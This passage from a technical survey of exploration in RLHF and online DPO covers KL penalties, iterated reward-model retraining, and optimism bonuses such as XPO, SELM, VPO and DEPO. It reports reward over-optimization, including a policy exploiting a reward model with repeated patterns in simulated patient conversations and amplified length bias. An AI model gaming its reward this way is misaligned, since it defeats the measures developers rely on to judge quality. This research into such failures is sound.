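| 0.03 | 1.6% | 32 |
| 0.02 | 0.19% | 259 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004% | 134,000 |

Kim and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for β. The proposition doesn't apply at β = 0.1, the value Xie and colleagues used in their own experiments. At 0.05 it guarantees only six wasted comparisons. The bound reaches the size of a real preference data set only when β is near 0.01.

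These figures depend on the scale of the rewards. The argument still holds if both rewards and β are multiplied by ten, so with rewards of 10 and 5 and β = 0.1, up to 134,000 comparisons could pass without success. Raters would prefer a to b more than 99 percent of the time if they saw the two together. Most pairs are much closer than that, given how often human raters disagree. The argument matters in the unusual case where a model could produce something far better than its normal answers but almost never does.

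### Why fast learning and failure are both possible

The KL penalty determines how rare a response can be under the reference policy and still be worth finding. In a choice between two responses, the best policy gives at least half the probability to one with a reward advantage of Δ only if the reference policy gives it odds of at least e^(−Δ/β). For an advantage of ½ at β = 0.1, that threshold is about 1 in 148, and a few hundred samples would normally find such a response. At β = 0.01, the threshold is about 1 in 5 · 10²¹. Passive exploration is sufficient under a strong penalty largely because the penalty outweighs the reward advantage of responses that are very rare under the reference policy.

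*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a guarantee. It considers rewards between 0 and 1, so every candidate for the best policy gives each response a probability within a factor of e^(1/β) of the reference policy's. The algorithm fits a reward model to all labels so far, uses the exact solution for that model as the next policy, and pairs a response from that policy with one from the reference policy. It adds no exploration bonus, yet its total regret over T rounds grows only like log T.

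The bound also contains the factor e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 but 485 million at β = 0.05. Wu and colleagues ran their simulations at β = 1 with six possible responses, and the method's total regret was only slightly higher than that of versions with a bonus. In that setting, every response keeps at least a third of its reference probability, so a bonus could add little to what ordinary sampling would find.

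*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) removes a different term from such bounds. The term measures how often new responses can still surprise a learner, and it can be very large for flexible models. In exchange, the paper's factor for β is (1/β) · e^(2/β), which grows even faster as β shrinks. The paper also compares the bounds for sampling with and without a bonus, and finds that plain sampling has the better guarantee when the penalty is strong and the bonus has the better one when it is weak. These are upper bounds, so they don't show at which β a real model would start to need the bonus.

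Kim and colleagues' theorem requires a batch size proportional to C(R)/λ, which is consistent with the failure Xie and colleagues construct. In the two-response example, that ratio is at least 1/(ε(1 − ε)), or about 268,000 at β = 0.01, before any other constants. Online DPO can waste 134,000 comparisons there because they are too few to fill even one batch of the required size. Kim and colleagues note that the earlier lower bounds concern how many comparisons are needed before learning starts, while their own result concerns how fast the error falls afterward.

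Splitting a fixed number of labels into many small rounds can do worse than starting with one large round, because a small first batch is more likely to miss the best response. Suppose C is the best response in the three-response example. A first batch of 100 pairs from the reference policy has an 18 percent chance of containing C, while a batch of 1,000 pairs has an 86 percent chance. If C is missing and the reward model happens to score it 0, the next policy produces it about 14,000 times less often than the reference policy did.

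Kang (2026) reports a more optimistic result in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*. Kang counts only the reward lost by choosing the response the learned reward model ranks highest, and ignores whether the policy gives every other response the right probability. By this measure, the total loss of passive online training stays below a fixed limit no matter how many rounds it runs. Even with offline training on the reference policy's responses, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

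The result assumes that the best response leads all others by some minimum margin under every reward function the learner considers. It also covers only responses that the reference policy can produce. A two-response problem much like Xie and colleagues' can meet both conditions if the learner considers only two possibilities, that a leads by ½ or that b does. The fixed limit then has to be large enough to include all the comparisons made before a first appears.

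Deliberate exploration is meant for these cases. In the two-response example, trying response a on purpose a few dozen times would settle the question that 134,000 passive comparisons may leave open. With real text, it is hard to choose which of the countless unfamiliar responses to try. Xie and colleagues address this by adding an optimism bonus to the DPO loss, although they expect the resulting optimization problem to become harder as β shrinks.

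## How repeated rounds change over-optimization in experiments

Passive exploration tends to correct overrated responses, so repeated rounds should reduce over-optimization even without an optimism bonus. The most detailed evidence comes from simulations that use a gold reward model in place of the raters.

### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, extended the gold-model method of Gao and colleagues to four rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. Each round had four steps:

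1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model labels the 1,000 pairs.
3. The researchers train a new proxy reward model, starting from the same pretrained model every time.
4. They optimize a policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning, measuring its gold score on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps.

The KL weight was only 0.0001, so the penalty barely constrained the policy. Coste and colleagues had needed a weight of 0.2 with the same gold model.

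In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence from the reference policy passed about 200, and it fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the reference policy kept positive gold scores even at high divergence. How well the rounds worked depended on three decisions:

| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons train the reward model | All rounds pooled; a sample from every round, 1,000 in total; the latest round only | Pooling was best, especially at divergences of 50 to 200 |
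| Which reward model the policy optimizes | The latest; the average or minimum score of all so far; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Where the policy starts each round | The reference policy; the last round's policy; a blend of earlier policies' weights | The reference policy was the most reliable |

Pooling gives the reward model more comparisons as well as fresher responses, with 4,000 by the fourth round versus 1,000 in the first. Training on only the latest round keeps the number at 1,000, which better isolates the effect of fresh responses. This version also avoided the collapse, which suggests that fresh responses help even without extra labels, although it was run with four random seeds instead of the usual eight. The experiment did not include a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the reference policy alone, so it is unclear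 how much of pooling's gain came from the extra labels.

With the 160-million-parameter reward models, optimizing the average or minimum of all the reward models' scores performed almost as well as pooling by the fourth round. Both methods require running every earlier reward model during training. Pooling requires running only one, but training that model takes more compute each round.

#### Why the gains level off

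Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Some slowing would occur even if every round worked equally well. In Gao and colleagues' untested formula, the gain from splitting a fixed distance into k rounds grows with log k, so the second round adds 0.69 units, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. The formula applies only loosely to these experiments, because it assumes each round continues from the previous round's policy, while the best runs restarted.

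Wolf and colleagues also looked for errors that can be missed in average scores. They rescaled the proxy and gold scores to the same mean and spread, then measured the distance between the two distributions. The distance shrank at first, as the policy approached the responses in the reward model's training data. In every round it grew again as optimization moved the policy beyond those responses, and it grew fastest in the first round. Some over-optimization remained after four rounds under every design.

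Repeated retraining is not guaranteed to converge. A known convergence result requires, among other things, that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in the policy's responses. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, because small changes in the scores can greatly alter the optimal policy.

#### Continuing from an over-optimized policy

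In the simulation, continuing from the last policy performed worst, even though restarting from the reference policy discards whatever the last policy learned. The policy over-optimized in the first round and again in the second, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Runs that sampled data the same way but restarted from the reference policy improved every round.

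Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of entropy, meaning that long optimization had left the policy with little variety in its responses. A better reward model then helps little, since reinforcement learning can only raise the probability of responses that the policy still produces. Blending the weights of earlier policies worked better and improved steadily, but it could not recover the most over-optimized runs.

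Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, offer a theoretical explanation for failures of this kind. A policy's responses earn scores now, but they also become the next reward model's training data. A policy that took both effects into account would maximize

r̂(x, y) + ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩.

Here I(x, y) is the shift in the reward model's parameters from giving that response slightly more weight in training, and g is the direction in which such a shift raises the policy's average score. If the reward model overrates a response, training on its correct label typically lowers that average, so the second term penalizes the response. Standard training omits this term. Gauthier and colleagues argue that without it, the policy can settle on overrated responses whose feedback reinforces the original error, which they call alignment collapse.

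Their theory assumes that reward-model training has a single best solution, which is not generally true for neural networks. In small-scale tests, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true reward. This is consistent with Wolf and colleagues' finding that blended policies did much better with the larger reward model. In a test on Llama-3.2-1B, a penalty that approximates the missing term prevented the collapse.

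### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model labels the same pair the same way every time and applies the same standard in every round, but people do not. Coste and colleagues found that flipping a quarter of the labels changed which methods worked. Under best-of-n sampling, optimizing the average score of five reward models caused over-optimization with noisy labels but not with clean ones. Taking the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the models, worked in both cases. The rankings that Wolf and colleagues found with clean labels might therefore change with human labels.

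Noise also makes labels less informative. Flipping a quarter of them at random halves the gap between a response's win rate and 50 percent, so detecting a slight preference takes about four times as many comparisons. Random errors average out with enough labels, but errors that raters share do not. If most raters favor confident answers regardless of accuracy, the reward model only learns this bias more thoroughly from additional labels. A gold model may have learned the same bias from human data. Because the experiment treats the gold model's score as the truth, a policy that exploits the bias would then appear to improve.

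The gold model also has coverage gaps. It is a neural network trained on a finite set of human comparisons, and a policy at a KL divergence of 200 may write text unlike anything in that set. The gold score for such text is partly an extrapolation, and no person has checked whether it matches the text's quality.

Human standards can also change between rounds. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, caution that their pool of raters changed during the project and that rater quality probably improved. Older models received different ratings than in an earlier experiment, and the researchers give raters' higher expectations, after getting used to better models, as one possible reason. In a simulation, first-round labels are still valid in the fourth round, which favors pooling labels across rounds, but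 when raters change, old labels may pull the reward model toward an outdated standard.

### Rounds with human raters

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early experiment with repeated rounds of human preference collection. Raters held open-ended conversations with models, mostly with 52 billion parameters, and chose the better of two responses at each turn. The reward model was less accurate when both responses scored highly. Excellent responses are harder to tell apart, their scores are closer together, and the data contained few of them.

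To see whether optimization exploited this weakness, Bai and colleagues split the data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimized a policy against one and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used to optimize the policy gave higher scores. This method can miss errors that both reward models share.

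To remedy this, they let raters talk to the optimized policies, whose responses were concentrated at the top of the score range. They added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models and policies, and repeated the process roughly weekly for about five weeks. Because optimization reduces the variety of a policy's responses, they had raters use several versions of the policy at the same time. This produced 22,000 helpfulness comparisons, in addition to 44,000 from the initial model and 52,000 from a version that usually picked the best of 16 responses.

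The final reward model predicted raters' choices correctly 74 percent of the time on comparisons from the initial model, 70 percent on those from best-of-16 sampling, and 67 percent on those from the repeated rounds. The comparisons thus became harder to predict with each new source. Raters clearly preferred the resulting policies to earlier ones, but by less than the reward model predicted. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of this shortfall to distribution shift, so the weekly updates did not eliminate over-optimization.

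The newest policies were trained with about 20 percent more data and better settings. To remove these advantages, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons from the initial model, and the other used an even mixture of all three sources. Raters clearly preferred the second policy.

This is good evidence that the source of the comparisons matters when their number is fixed. It is weaker evidence for repeated rounds in particular, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-16 sampling. The newer labels may also have been better because the pool of raters was improving, although Anthropic's researchers and the raters agreed on only about 63 percent of comparisons.

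#### Fifteen generations at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer process at Meta, which produced 15 generations of a model for chatting with fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators ranked responses to conversations from internal testing and real use. The team trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on these rankings, then used them to train the next chat model. Eight generations were released to the public, and in seven-day trials with randomly chosen users, seven of them increased engagement over the baseline, by up to 19.4 percent on the measure of depth.

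To guard against over-optimization, the developers filtered out comparisons in which the responses differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to rely on such features. Before testing each candidate on users, they also evaluated it with a second reward model that scored responses in pairs.

Gains can evidently continue well beyond three rounds when people supply the feedback. But between rounds the developers also changed the annotation questions and added capabilities such as image generation, and they report no parallel series trained on a fixed data set. The user trials are stronger evidence than a rising reward score because they do not depend on the reward model's scoring of the policy trained against it. However, they measure engagement, and people may talk longer to a model without being better off.

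### Fresh responses without fresh labels

Some of the advantage of online training does not depend on new human judgments. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), using policies of 770 million parameters in the main experiments. An 11-billion-parameter gold model labeled a fixed set of pairs for each of four tasks. Offline training used these pairs directly. Online training sampled new pairs from the current policy and labeled them with a proxy preference model trained on the same fixed set.

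Both methods eventually over-optimized. Online training nevertheless reached a higher peak win rate on all four tasks and generally did better at the same KL divergence, even though the researchers tried more settings for the offline method. They then tested five explanations:

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data include a wider range of responses | Train offline on all the online run's pairs, in shuffled order | Little improvement, except on Chat Arena conversations |
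| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs from the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the starting policy |
| Offline policies are worse at ranking responses | Compare ranking accuracy with win rate | Offline policies ranked the fixed pairs better but wrote worse responses |
| A loss that contrasts two responses causes the gap | Train only on the preferred response | The gap remained, except on Chat Arena |
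| The policies are too small | Use policies of up to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The shuffling test bears most directly on coverage. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly. A little shuffling did no harm, but thorough shuffling removed most of the benefit. So a comparison seems to help most when the current policy is likely to produce its responses. Likewise, in the best offline data sets, at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy.

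Coverage mattered more in some conditions. When the policy trained only on preferred responses, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training, and larger policies also made better use of shuffled data on two of three tasks. The experiment does not test whether fresh labels repair a reward model, because the researchers never retrained the proxy on them. But the results do mean that when online DPO outperforms offline DPO, this is not, on its own, evidence that new labels filled a gap in coverage. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes that fixed preference data may miss failures that arise only in the model's own outputs.

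#### Best-and-worst-of-eight pairs

A widely accessible recipe from 2024 relies on the same kind of substitute labels. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, wanted to reproduce repeated preference collection with open data and could not afford human raters. They cite a striking figure from Bai and colleagues' training run, an average density ratio above e²⁵, or about 72 billion, as a reason not to rely on a fixed data set. Their own procedure starts with an 8-billion-parameter model and runs for three rounds of 20,000 prompts:

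1. Sample eight responses to each prompt from the current policy, half at a higher temperature, which makes the sampling more random.
2. Score them with a frozen reward model.
3. Make the highest-scoring response the preferred one and the lowest-scoring response the rejected one.
4. Run DPO on the pairs from all rounds so far, with β = 0.1.

Length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 10.2 percent for the starting model, 22.5 percent after offline DPO and 31.3 percent after the three rounds. The gain over offline DPO may not come from repetition alone, because the selection of extreme pairs also differed.

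Pairing the best and worst of eight responses gives a clearer contrast than pairing two random ones, but it is a weak form of exploration. A response with probability 0.001 appears among eight samples only 0.8 percent of the time. If it appears and the reward model wrongly scores it lowest, it becomes the rejected response, and training lowers its probability further. A human rater could correct that mistake, but here the reward model both selects and labels the pair.

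Dong and colleagues found that repeated rounds amplified the frozen reward model's slight bias toward long answers. Subtracting a length penalty shortened the average answer by 42 percent and raised the AlpacaEval score to 38.1 percent, but lowered the score on another chat benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 29.1 to 22.1. They could also raise the AlpacaEval score to 44.8 percent, but scores on academic tests then dropped significantly, which suggests over-optimization of the benchmark.

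Dong and colleagues continued each round from the last policy and saw no loss of performance compared with restarting, in contrast to the failed recoveries in Wolf and colleagues' simulation. Dong and colleagues always measured the KL penalty from the original reference policy and gave it a weight of 0.1. The simulation used a weight of 0.0001 and changed the reference policy each round. Continuing from the last policy may therefore be safe as long as that policy has not already over-optimized, although the two experiments also used different training algorithms.

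The problem persists in newer models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a policy wrote up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient, and a reward model scored each one. The policy had learned to exploit the reward model with repeated patterns when it wrote single replies, and it used the same patterns in the longer conversations.

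## Optimism bonuses in direct preference optimization

Deliberate exploration requires a rule for choosing which unfamiliar responses to show raters. A standard rule in reinforcement learning is optimism under uncertainty, which means acting as if the most favorable reward function that fits the data were true. The policy earns a high reward if that function is true; otherwise, its responses turn out worse than expected, and the new labels rule the function out. Pessimistic methods such as χPO instead act as if the least favorable reward function that fits the data were true.

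Searching through every reward function that fits the data is generally intractable for large models. In May 2024, three groups independently proposed replacing the search with one extra term in the DPO loss. The best known of these methods is exploratory preference optimization (XPO), by Xie and colleagues.

### From the DPO loss to the XPO objective

The derivation starts from the relation behind DPO. For every response y, the best policy satisfies

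β log(π_opt(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) = r(x, y) − V\*(x),

where V\*(x) = β log Z(x) is the highest value of J_β that any policy can reach on the prompt. The relation also works in the other direction. Any policy π is the best policy for some reward function r_π, with its own highest value V_π. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing a view of the rewards, and the DPO loss measures how well that view fits the comparisons.

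Among the policies that fit well, an optimistic method should pick the one with the largest V_π. But adding 1 to every reward raises V_π by 1 without changing the policy or any predicted comparison, so something has to fix the overall level. One way is to hold the average reward of the reference policy's responses constant. Writing E_ref for an average over those responses, the relation becomes

V_π = E_ref[r_π] − β · E_ref[log(π/π_ref)].

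The first term is now constant, and π_ref does not depend on the policy in training. The most optimistic policy is therefore the one with the lowest average log π on the reference policy's responses. XPO accordingly minimizes

α · Σ log π(ỹ_i | x_i) + Σ (DPO loss on comparison i),

where ỹ_i is the response that the reference policy contributed to comparison i.

Suppose raters have compared only A and B in the three-response example, and C's reward could be 0 or 1. Two policies fit the labels equally well at β = 0.05:

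| Assumed reward of C | Probability of A, B and C | Average log π on reference responses | V_π minus the average reference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7%, 8.3%, almost 0% | −1.06 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 2.6%, 0.2%, 97.1% | −4.59 | 0.195 |

DPO has no reason to prefer either policy. XPO prefers the second for any positive α, so raters immediately start seeing C.

The bonus has no term for C, but it lowers the probabilities of the familiar responses A and B, which leaves more probability for other responses such as C. The labels allow this because they fix only the ratio between A and B, so both probabilities can fall together. Song and colleagues' proof that offline DPO can fail relies on the same shift. XPO encourages it deliberately because raters will check the unfamiliar response in the next round.

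The weight α has to be small enough for the labels to correct a wrong guess. If C is really worth 0, a policy that treats it as worth 1 has an average loss about 0.12 higher per comparison, but it also receives a bonus of 3.5α per comparison. With only these two policies to choose from, training selects the correct one if α is below about 0.03. Above that, the policy keeps answering C however many labels arrive, because the total added loss and the total bonus grow at the same rate. In their theory, Xie and colleagues make α proportional to β and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds.

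Xie and colleagues show that the relation also holds for language models, which write one token at a time. A policy's log-ratio for a whole response equals the response's reward minus a constant, plus the policy's errors in valuing each token. The DPO loss implicitly reduces these errors. The proof requires that each action have only one possible result, as when a model appends a token to its own text. Xie and colleagues do not think the unmodified DPO objective is suitable when the same action can have different results. The bonus also makes the objective non-convex, so training may stop at a poor solution, although for simple policies the problem becomes convex again when β is large.

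#### Why one response comes from the reference policy

Xie and colleagues justify XPO's mixed pairs, with one response from the current policy and one from π_ref, by splitting regret into two parts. Let e(x, y) = β log(π/π_ref) − r(x, y) be the error in the reward that the policy implies for a response. Then

regret(π) = β · E_ref[log π − log π_opt] + (E_π[e] − E_ref[e]).

The first part is negative when the policy is more optimistic than the truth justifies. The second is the error in the predicted reward gap between the current policy's responses and the reference policy's, which is exactly what a comparison between one response from each policy tests. The example shows how the two parts divide the regret:

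| Policy assumes C is worth | C is really worth | Optimism part | Prediction-error part | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.176 | 0.001 | 0.177 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.176 | 0.970 | 0.794 |

The first row shows the kind of regret that persists under passive exploration and that the bonus prevents. The regret in the second row is much larger in the short run, but all of it comes from a prediction error that 97 percent of the new pairs can reveal. Using the bonus therefore risks a larger temporary loss to avoid a smaller one that could persist. The temporary loss matters if real users receive the exploratory responses.

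The guarantee holds whether the second response comes from the reference policy, any other fixed policy, or a randomly chosen earlier policy.

#### The XPO experiment

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using the prompts and training procedure of Dong and colleagues. A fixed preference model served as the simulated rater. In each of three rounds, the model answered every prompt twice, and the two methods differed only in the bonus:

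| | AlpacaEval 2.0: DPO | AlpacaEval 2.0: XPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: XPO | GSM8K: DPO | GSM8K: XPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 23.27 | 22.14 | 19.2 | 18.7 | 77.79 | 76.57 |
| Round 2 | 23.68 | 24.65 | 20.1 | 23.2 | 72.10 | 75.51 |
| Round 3 | 27.33 | 29.35 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 72.93 | 75.97 |

The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems. XPO started slightly behind and finished 2.0 points ahead on AlpacaEval and 2.3 points ahead on Arena-Hard. However, Xie and colleagues warn that runs with different random seeds can differ by 3 to 4 points on the chat benchmarks, so these gains could be noise.

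The final model from Dong and colleagues' best-and-worst-of-eight recipe scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval and 23.1 on Arena-Hard in the same evaluation. XPO scored slightly lower on AlpacaEval and higher on Arena-Hard, while generating a quarter as many responses.

Xie and colleagues left this experiment out of the main text when they published the paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They kept the objective and main theorem, and described their focus as "purely theoretical." They also changed their description of XPO from the first "practical" algorithm of its kind to the first "simple" one.

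### How SELM and VPO differ

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, started with a separate reward model. They added a bonus to its training objective, equal to α times the highest reward it gives any response, so that it would fit the labels while still allowing for an excellent response. They then measured that reward relative to the reference policy's average and added a KL penalty. Substituting the policy's log-ratios for the reward reduces the bonus to −αβ · E_ref[log π], up to a constant. Their method, SELM, therefore has almost the same bonus as XPO.

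*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) instead added the best achievable value of J_β. It fixed the reward's free constant by requiring the reward to average zero under a chosen calibration policy π_cal. The resulting method, VPO, pushes the policy away from π_cal. Reversing the sign of the bonus pulls the policy toward π_cal, which gives a pessimistic method for offline data.

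| | XPO | SELM | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term added to the DPO loss | α · sum of log π | αβ · average of log π | αβ · average of log(π/π_ref) |
| Responses in that term | From the original reference policy | From the previous round's policy | From a fixed calibration policy |
| Responses that raters compare | One from the current policy, one from the reference policy | A new response ranked against two existing ones, keeping the best and worst | Two from the current policy |

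Dividing by π_ref does not change which policy is best, so the bonuses differ mainly in which responses they make less likely. Cen and colleagues point out that XPO and SELM correspond to particular choices of π_cal.

The choice of π_cal can reverse the bonus's effect. If π_cal always answered C in the example, the bonus would lower the probability of C. The average log π would be −0.03 for the policy based on C being worth 1 and −16.5 for the one based on C being worth 0, so the bonus would favor the second. The method would still be optimistic, but about how much better A and B might be than C. The bonus therefore encourages new responses only if the calibration policy produces familiar ones.

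SELM replaces its reference policy after every round, so its bonus can start to discourage a good response soon after SELM finds it. Each round trains on its own third of the prompts and averages both the DPO loss and the bonus over them, so the balance between the two depends on the bonus's weight, α, rather than on the total number of labels. Accumulating feedback therefore doesn't by itself make the DPO loss dominate, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues expect.

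"Self-Exploring Language Models" compares SELM with repeated rounds of DPO on 61,000 prompts, using a 0.4-billion-parameter model as the simulated rater. After three rounds, SELM's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 24.25 percent when training started from Zephyr-7B, compared with 22.19 percent for DPO, and 34.67 percent when it started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 33.17 percent for DPO. SELM had no advantage on Zephyr in the first two rounds. The Zephyr runs used a weight of α = 0.001 on the optimism bonus. Lowering α to 0.0001 gave nearly the same behavior as DPO, while a large α made the method less effective.

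### The objection that the bonus cancels out

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (October 2025) argues that the usual theory behind these bonuses fails to produce optimism. It considers a reward model trained to fit the comparisons and also to make the best achievable J_β as large as possible. For a given reward function, that best value is

β log E_ref[exp(r/β)].

Replacing r with the policy's log-ratio turns the average into E_ref[π/π_ref], which is the sum of the policy's probabilities and so always equals 1. Its logarithm is zero, so the bonus disappears and leaves ordinary DPO.

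The paper's abstract describes this as a bias toward the reference policy, but under the standard KL penalty the proof shows only that the bonus has no effect. The bias appears with other penalties, such as the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), for which the same construction rewards a high value of E_ref[log(π/π_ref)]. This is the XPO bonus with its sign reversed, and it is largest when the policy equals π_ref.

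The cancellation results from the free constant in the reward. Writing rewards as log-ratios sets the highest achievable value to zero for every policy, so a bonus for a high value is the same for all of them. XPO, SELM and VPO avoid this by measuring the value relative to some set of responses. The paper acknowledges that the implemented versions still work and includes them as special cases of its own framework. Its narrower criticism of VPO is that, in practice, the method replaces samples from π_cal with rejected responses, whose average reward need not be zero.

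The proposed repair begins with a test for optimism: the bonus should push harder toward responses that earlier policies rarely produced, with π_ref used as a proxy for those policies. Under the standard KL penalty, the repaired bonus is E_ref[u], where u can be any positive function that stays above a fixed threshold and falls as π(y | x) rises. Choosing u = 1 − log π gives the XPO bonus, which passes the test. The paper also tries a function linear in π, one equal to 1/π, and one based on the inverse hyperbolic tangent. It applies them only to rejected responses so that preferred ones don't lose probability.

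#### Results for the repaired bonuses

The main experiments ran three rounds on two models, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated rater. These are win rates against the starting model under the standard KL penalty:

| Method | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
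| Three new bonuses | 79.7 to 81.0 | 74.3 to 75.0 |

The older bonuses each beat DPO on one model and lost to it on the other. Across five repeated runs, the scores of DPO and the new bonuses had standard deviations of around 1 point. The new bonuses' advantage over DPO was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in 13 of 18 comparisons across three kinds of penalty. The repeated runs did not include XPO, SELM or VPO, so the ranking among the bonuses is less certain. On AlpacaEval, two of the three new bonuses beat DPO's score of 25.72 on the Llama model, with 28.27 and 26.10, but the third scored 24.90.

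The uncorrected bonus behaved largely as predicted. It gave the same results as DPO under the standard penalty and did worse than no bonus in three of four tests under the two other penalties.

A further experiment tested the situation for which deliberate exploration is intended. The researchers took 17,000 mathematics problems and removed those that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts, leaving about 12,000 whose correct answers the model rarely produced. A program checked the answers. The following figures give the percentage of test problems for which at least one of 16 attempts was correct:

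| Benchmark | DPO | New bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.8 | 92.8 to 93.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8 | 64.6 to 65.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2 | 28.2 to 29.5 |

The gains of up to 8 points in mathematics are larger than those in chat, consistent with the theory that a bonus helps most when good responses are rare. Exploration is also easier to reward in mathematics, because a checker can verify a correct answer however unusual it is. In chat, exploration risks shifting probability from familiar responses to nonsense. GPT-4 rated the final-round chat responses on a scale from 0 (coherent) to 3 (meaningless). Under the standard penalty, DPO averaged 1.24 and the new bonuses averaged 1.08 to 1.32, so exploration did not noticeably reduce coherence.

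### A bonus computed from past comparisons

Rarity under the reference policy is an imperfect measure of uncertainty. Raters may already have compared a rare response many times, and a common one may differ from the others in a way nobody has tested. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces DEPO, a method that computes the bonus from the comparisons collected so far.

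DEPO represents each response by features φ(x, y), taken from the reference model's internal activations and reduced to 512 numbers. A pair is represented by the difference between its two feature lists, ψ. The method records which differences raters have already judged in the matrix

M_t = λI + Σ ψ_s ψ_sᵀ,

where λ is a small positive constant, I is the identity matrix, and the sum covers all past pairs. The uncertainty about the reward gap in a new pair is

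b_t = γ_t · √(ψᵀ M_t⁻¹ ψ),

where γ_t sets the scale. Suppose λ = 1 and raters have judged 99 pairs that differ by one unit in the same direction. The square root is then 0.1 for another such pair, but 1 for a pair that differs by one unit in a direction nobody has tested.

In theory, the bonus is the average of

σ(β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − β log(π(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x)) + b_t),

where y comes from the policy in training and y′ from a separate sampling policy. This is an optimistic estimate of the chance that y beats y′. Computing it exactly would require new samples during every update, so DEPO instead uses past pairs and includes only the log-ratio of y′. In the published formula, that log-ratio has a plus sign, the opposite of its sign in the theoretical bonus. Followed literally, the formula raises the probability of y′ instead of lowering it.

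The practical version also uses uncertainty differently. Since b_t for a past pair does not depend on the policy, it can only change how strongly the bonus acts on that pair. The slope of σ is 0.25 at 0 and 0.20 at 1, so when the log-ratio is near zero, greater uncertainty weakens the effect. With the theoretical sign, this would keep poorly tested responses from losing probability too soon, which is one of the method's stated aims, but it explores less directly than seeking out responses with a large b_t.

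#### The DEPO bound

The theory measures preference regret, which is how much less often the current policy beats the sampling policy than the best policy would, added up over T rounds. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of d features, with weights of total length at most S. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that both versions share, the bound is

e^(O(S)) · d√T

in general, and

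e^(O(S)) · √d · (√(T/γ) + 1/γ²)

if the pairs in every round vary by at least γ in every feature direction. Here γ is a measure of diversity, unrelated to the scale γ_t.

Zhang and colleagues present the second bound as an improvement for diverse data, but under their own assumptions it can improve on the general bound by at most constant or logarithmic factors. They require each ψ to have length at most 1. The average squared components of ψ along d orthogonal directions therefore sum to at most 1, so γ cannot exceed 1/d. Setting γ = 1/d in √(dT/γ) gives d√T, the same as the general bound, and any smaller γ gives a worse bound.

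#### The DEPO experiments

The main experiment again used three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a reward model as the simulated rater. It included POPO, an earlier bonus that also uses the estimated chance of winning a comparison:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Win rate on held-out prompts | Breadth of feature coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1 ± 0.6 | 72.5 ± 0.7 | 0.73 |
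| XPO | 38.2 ± 0.7 | 72.9 ± 0.6 | 0.75 |
| POPO | 40.1 ± 0.7 | 73.2 ± 0.5 | 0.77 |
| DEPO | 41.6 ± 0.6 | 74.1 ± 0.5 | 0.81 |

The last column would be 1 if the comparisons covered all feature directions equally. DEPO's comparisons were the most varied, as intended. The table also provides an independent test of XPO. XPO scored 2.1 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval, a gain that nearly matches the one in the original experiment and is larger than the reported spread. On held-out prompts, XPO's advantage was only 0.4 points.

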